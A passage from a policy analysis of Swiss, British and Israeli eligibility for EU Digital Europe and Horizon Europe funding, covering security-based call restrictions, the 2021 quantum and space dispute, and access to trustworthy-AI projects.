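| Digital Europe | Associated from 2025 | Not associated | Not associated |
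| AI calls under Article 12(6) | Eligible, 2025–2027 | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Cybersecurity and semiconductor calls in Digital Europe | No access | No access | No access |
| Horizon Europe | Associated from 2025 | Associated from 2024 | Associated since 2021 |
| Horizon Europe calls on AI and quantum technology, 2025 | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

### Switzerland

On 31 March 2025 the Commission told Switzerland that it had passed the assessment for calls under Article 12(6). According to SERI, this opened every 2025–2027 call on supercomputing, AI, skills and deployment to Swiss applicants who meet the conditions in the work programme.

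The clearance lasts three years, which gives Swiss applicants more certainty than they had in Horizon Europe, where the Commission first cleared Switzerland for 2025 alone. Swiss researchers did not learn until 12 December 2025, when SERI reported it, that they could enter the restricted calls for 2026 and 2027.

Cybersecurity and semiconductors remain closed to Swiss organisations. The University of Fribourg's *Digital* (2025), citing information from SERI, reports that neither area was part of the validation process, so the closure does not mean that Switzerland failed a security assessment. Swiss organisations can join a Digital Europe project to train chip specialists, because it comes under the skills objective, but not a project under the semiconductor objective. In the EU's joint undertaking for chips, they can receive Horizon Europe money but not Digital Europe money.

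Türkiye, Ukraine and the Western Balkan countries are also associated without access to cybersecurity calls, so Switzerland has not been singled out. In its work programme, the European Commission (2026) cites Russia's war against Ukraine as a reason why cybersecurity matters more than ever, yet Ukraine's association does not give it access to the cybersecurity calls.

Swiss partners have a financial advantage over other outsiders. The Commission generally pays half the budget of a Digital Europe project, and SERI may cover up to the other half of a Swiss partner's costs in selected calls.

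After associating to both EU programmes, Switzerland also rejoined EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, as its 38th participating state, EuroHPC JU announced. Switzerland had belonged to EuroHPC in 2019 and 2020 and helped to buy the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, according to e2-news' *Digital Europe Programme now open to Switzerland*.

### The United Kingdom

The UK is a non-associated country in every EU programme except Horizon Europe and Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, according to UKRO's *Other EU Programmes* (2024). As of December 2024, the UK had no scheme to pay the costs of British organisations that join Digital Europe projects as unfunded partners. A British laboratory would therefore have to cover its own costs in a project where a Swiss laboratory might have all its costs covered.

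The UK joined EuroHPC on 13 May 2024, but only the part funded by Horizon Europe. The UK government's *UK joins European super-computing scheme* puts that part at more than £770 million for 2021–2027. British organisations cannot receive EuroHPC grants funded by Digital Europe, because the UK does not contribute to that programme. Some Horizon-funded calls are restricted too. The EU reimburses the UK for these, but British organisations still miss out on the partnerships.

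The UK also hosts one of the AI Factory Antennas that the Commission lists in its evaluation of Digital Europe. Each antenna works with an AI Factory, a European centre that combines supercomputers with support for AI developers. EuroHPC selected the antennas through a call with a Horizon Europe reference number, as AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025) shows, so the British antenna does not show that the UK has access to Digital Europe. EuroHPC used the same call to select Switzerland's antenna, which uses the country's Alps computing infrastructure.

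EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, runs the British antenna with EUR 10 million from the EU and the UK government, according to the University of Edinburgh's *€10m project to accelerate AI use in UK*. Its partner is HammerHAI, an AI Factory coordinated from Stuttgart. Their agreement gives British users access to a new AI supercomputer in Stuttgart, according to HLRS's *HammerHAI Partners with University of Edinburgh to Advance AI Capabilities in Industry*. EPCC also offers workshops and consultancy.

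Being associated to Horizon Europe but not Digital Europe may become a bigger problem as the EU combines funds. At a December 2025 meeting with EU officials, the UK complained of barriers where access to Horizon Europe money depends on taking part in another programme, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes* (2025). AI gigafactories, very large computing sites planned by the EU, are a possible example. They draw on Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and the Connecting Europe Facility, an infrastructure fund, according to Croatia's Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation. The UK contributes only to Horizon Europe among these three.

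### Israel

Article 12 does not appear to be the reason for Israel's absence from Digital Europe. In its November 2023 country list, the European Commission recorded that no country covered by the European Neighbourhood Policy, which includes Israel, had expressed interest in joining, and it repeated this in July 2024. The Commission therefore probably had no Israeli application to refuse, although this does not explain why it had removed Israel from the list in April 2023. Israeli organisations are in the same basic position as British ones.

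Israel is still associated with Horizon Europe, a separate programme, according to the European Commission's *List of Participating Countries in Horizon Europe* (10 July 2026). Members of the European Parliament's Left group have criticised this, arguing that the programme risks funding work linked to human rights violations. In July 2025 the Commission proposed suspending Israel's access to the European Innovation Council's start-up funding, which is part of Horizon Europe, on human rights grounds. The July 2026 list shows no such suspension. Even a full suspension from Horizon Europe would not change Israel's position in Digital Europe, because it is not associated with that programme.

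Under 2013 guidelines that apply in both programmes, the Commission excludes certain Israeli organisations because of their location or activities in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967.

### The 2021 dispute over Horizon Europe

A dispute over Article 22(5) of the Horizon Europe regulation brought the three countries together. The article lets the Commission limit participation to protect the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". These grounds are broader than the security reasons in Article 12 and closer to Article 18(4) of the Digital Europe regulation, which also mentions strategic autonomy.

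In early March 2021 the Commission circulated a draft work programme that closed several quantum calls to all non-EU countries except Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and reserved some space calls for member states alone. Science|Business' *Israel, Switzerland and UK face exclusion from major EU quantum and space* (2021) first reported the news. In the draft, the Commission said it wanted independent European capacity in quantum computing, which has military uses, and feared that foreign export controls could cut off parts for space projects. Research Professional News' *Eligibility restrictions “would disrupt essential collaborations”* counted seven quantum and nine space calls affected.

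The plan surprised researchers, including some inside the EU. Tommaso Calarco, a Germany-based physicist who helped lead the EU's quantum research programme, told Science|Business that nobody had expected it. Klaus Ensslin of ETH Zurich called it "a blow also to European quantum research", since the three countries were particularly strong in the field. Nadav Katz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem said they "give more than they take". Tal David, head of Israel's national quantum initiative, thought the security fears were premature because most joint work was still close to basic science. He also predicted that the EU would move on to AI. Tilman Esslinger, another ETH physicist, also opposed the plan but was less surprised, because quantum technology had become so important to governments.

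Within days the Commission put Switzerland back into the quantum calls, though not the space calls. Robert-Jan Smits, a former head of the Commission's research department, still objected. He said in Science|Business' *Switzerland pencilled back into quantum plans, but no access for UK, Israel* (2021) that the EU had set out to abolish barriers to scientific cooperation, not to create new ones.

The most influential objections came from member states. In late April, Germany circulated a declaration saying that the Commission had given no "sufficient or convincing justification" and that Germany would reject this part of the work programme. It wanted the Commission to protect sensitive knowledge through association and grant agreements instead. It also warned that the excluded countries might spend their money on cooperation outside the EU. Other governments widely supported the declaration,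 according to Science|Business' *Germany leads pushback against proposal to limit research cooperation* (2021). University groups in Germany, France and the UK had called for the same change a few days earlier.

The Commission replied in a note to governments dated 19 May, which kept the principle but cut the number of restricted actions from 77 to 49, or 4.2% of the total. Organisations from associated countries would be ineligible unless their governments met certain conditions, such as giving EU organisations access to equivalent programmes and reporting planned foreign takeovers. Science|Business' *Brussels stands firm on plan to limit foreign access* (2021) also describes a split inside the Commission, with Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, suspected of wanting more limits and Margrethe Vestager, the competition and digital chief, arguing for openness.

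Governments and the Commission reached a compromise on 3 June that let associated countries join sensitive projects if they gave assurances that they would protect the EU's interests. The Commission postponed 21 quantum and space calls until October while it worked out what those assurances should be, according to Science|Business' *Sun up* (2021). Mariya Gabriel, the research commissioner, pointed out that more than 1,000 other calls were open to international partners. The European Commission promised in *Commission to invest €14.7 billion from Horizon Europe* (2021) that limits would be "exceptional and duly justified".

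Israel gave the required guarantees and entered the quantum projects at the end of 2021. Switzerland remained excluded, despite its brief return to the plans in March 2021. The Commission had seemed ready to admit the UK, but it shut British organisations out again in October 2022. They were still excluded from quantum calls in March 2024, even after the UK's association.

The main change came in the 2025 work programme, which made all three countries eligible for calls on AI and quantum technology. Science|Business reported that Israel was still excluded from some space calls. The UK and Switzerland have since gained access to the restricted calls for 2026 and 2027, although SERI notes that some calls remain reserved for EU and EEA countries.

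### What the exclusions did

The best-documented harm came in October 2022, when British companies that had already won places in funded quantum projects learned that they could not take part, according to Science|Business' *The UK faces exclusion from high-level Horizon calls in quantum* (2022). Their partners had to replace them or lose the grant, and Calarco said replacing British and Swiss partners was "not easy". He said the Commission had not seen enough evidence that the UK would give EU researchers equal access to UK programmes. The Commission also worried that companies outside Europe might buy British start-ups that had learned from the projects.

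The Swiss firm ID Quantique set up a company in Vienna to get around the exclusion. It was unclear whether this would work, because the rule covered ownership as well as location. The same approach would fail in Digital Europe's cybersecurity calls.

Other predictions are harder to confirm. Some scientists expected the EU to fall out of the top tier of quantum research, and others expected excluded countries to look for new partners. Science|Business reported that the UK signed a quantum agreement with the United States after months of uncertainty over EU access, but the UK might have done so anyway. Nathan Johnson, a quantum researcher at University College London, thought the effect on the UK could be limited because the country had its own good public and private funding.

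British participation in Horizon Europe is still below its 2014–2020 average, according to the December 2025 minutes. The UK attributes this partly to not being associated with the programme in 2021–2023. This is evidence that being outside a programme, as the UK is with Digital Europe, harms participation, but it provides little evidence about the effect of restricting individual calls.

### Complaints that also apply to Digital Europe

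The objectors quoted in 2021 were talking about Horizon Europe, and none mentioned Article 12. No comparable public campaign against Article 12 seems to have followed. In the main recorded criticism, participants in the programme's interim evaluation complained about slow ownership checks, not the exclusion of particular countries. This is not very surprising, since the UK and Israel are outside the programme and the Commission cleared Switzerland for the restricted AI calls three months after it joined.

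Several of the 2021 arguments still apply. The loss of expertise is a fair objection to the closed cybersecurity calls, because a Swiss company with skills the EU lacks cannot take part. Germany's argument for less drastic measures also applies to these calls, since Article 12(5) does not allow for assurances and guarantees like those in Article 12(6).

A more recent British complaint is that decisions under Article 22(5) come too late for partners to be sure who is eligible. Switzerland avoids this problem in Digital Europe because its clearance runs to 2027. Foreign-owned companies still face uncertainty because they may be waiting for approval of a guarantee even after their project has won funding.

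David's argument about basic science is much weaker for Digital Europe, which pays for deployment, where the security risk is more immediate. His prediction about AI was partly right. AI became a restricted area in both Digital Europe and Horizon Europe, but by 2025 Israel, the UK and Switzerland could all enter Horizon Europe's restricted AI calls.

### Cooperation on trustworthy AI

The EU uses "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is lawful, safe and respectful of people's rights. The aims of the European Commission's (2025) Digital Europe work programme for 2025–2027 include AI for health care and enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

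The restrictions mostly affect testing and health. They cover AI in medical imaging, AI image screening in medical centres and the new testing facilities for AI products. Swiss organisations can apply for all three, but British and Israeli organisations cannot apply for any. Companies based in the UK or Israel also cannot use the testing facilities. When Croatia's Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation announced the screening call, which was due to fund two projects, it told applicants to check carefully which countries were eligible (*10th round of calls for proposals under Digital Europe Programme*).

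Work on legal compliance is more open. The ten topics under Article 12(6) include neither enforcement of the AI Act nor a 2026 call for digital tools that help organisations comply with regulation. A British company might therefore join such a project as a subcontractor or unfunded partner, if the call allows it.

Horizon Europe is the main route for funded work. In January 2026 the Commission opened two calls worth EUR 307.3 million to applicants from the EU and several associated countries, including the UK. The larger call, worth EUR 221.8 million, focused on trustworthy AI and data services, according to *UK businesses and academia eligible for new EU funding on AI*, published by the EU's diplomatic service. That is about twice the combined budget of Digital Europe's restricted AI topics, but only part of it is for trustworthy AI, because the call also covers robotics, quantum technology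 and more than EUR 40 million of open internet software. The antennas add access to computing power, which British and Swiss developers can use to train and test models.

These routes preserve joint research better than joint deployment. For example, a British university could use a Horizon Europe grant to develop a way to check whether a cancer-screening system works equally well for different groups of patients. If European hospitals then introduced the system through a restricted Digital Europe call, the British university could not receive funding to test it there, although a Swiss university could.

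It is too early to say how often this happens, because the interim evaluation only covers the period up to December 2024, before Switzerland joined and before the 2025–2027 AI calls opened. The eligibility rules make it reasonable to predict that these projects will lose British and Israeli expertise, but this effect has not yet been measured.
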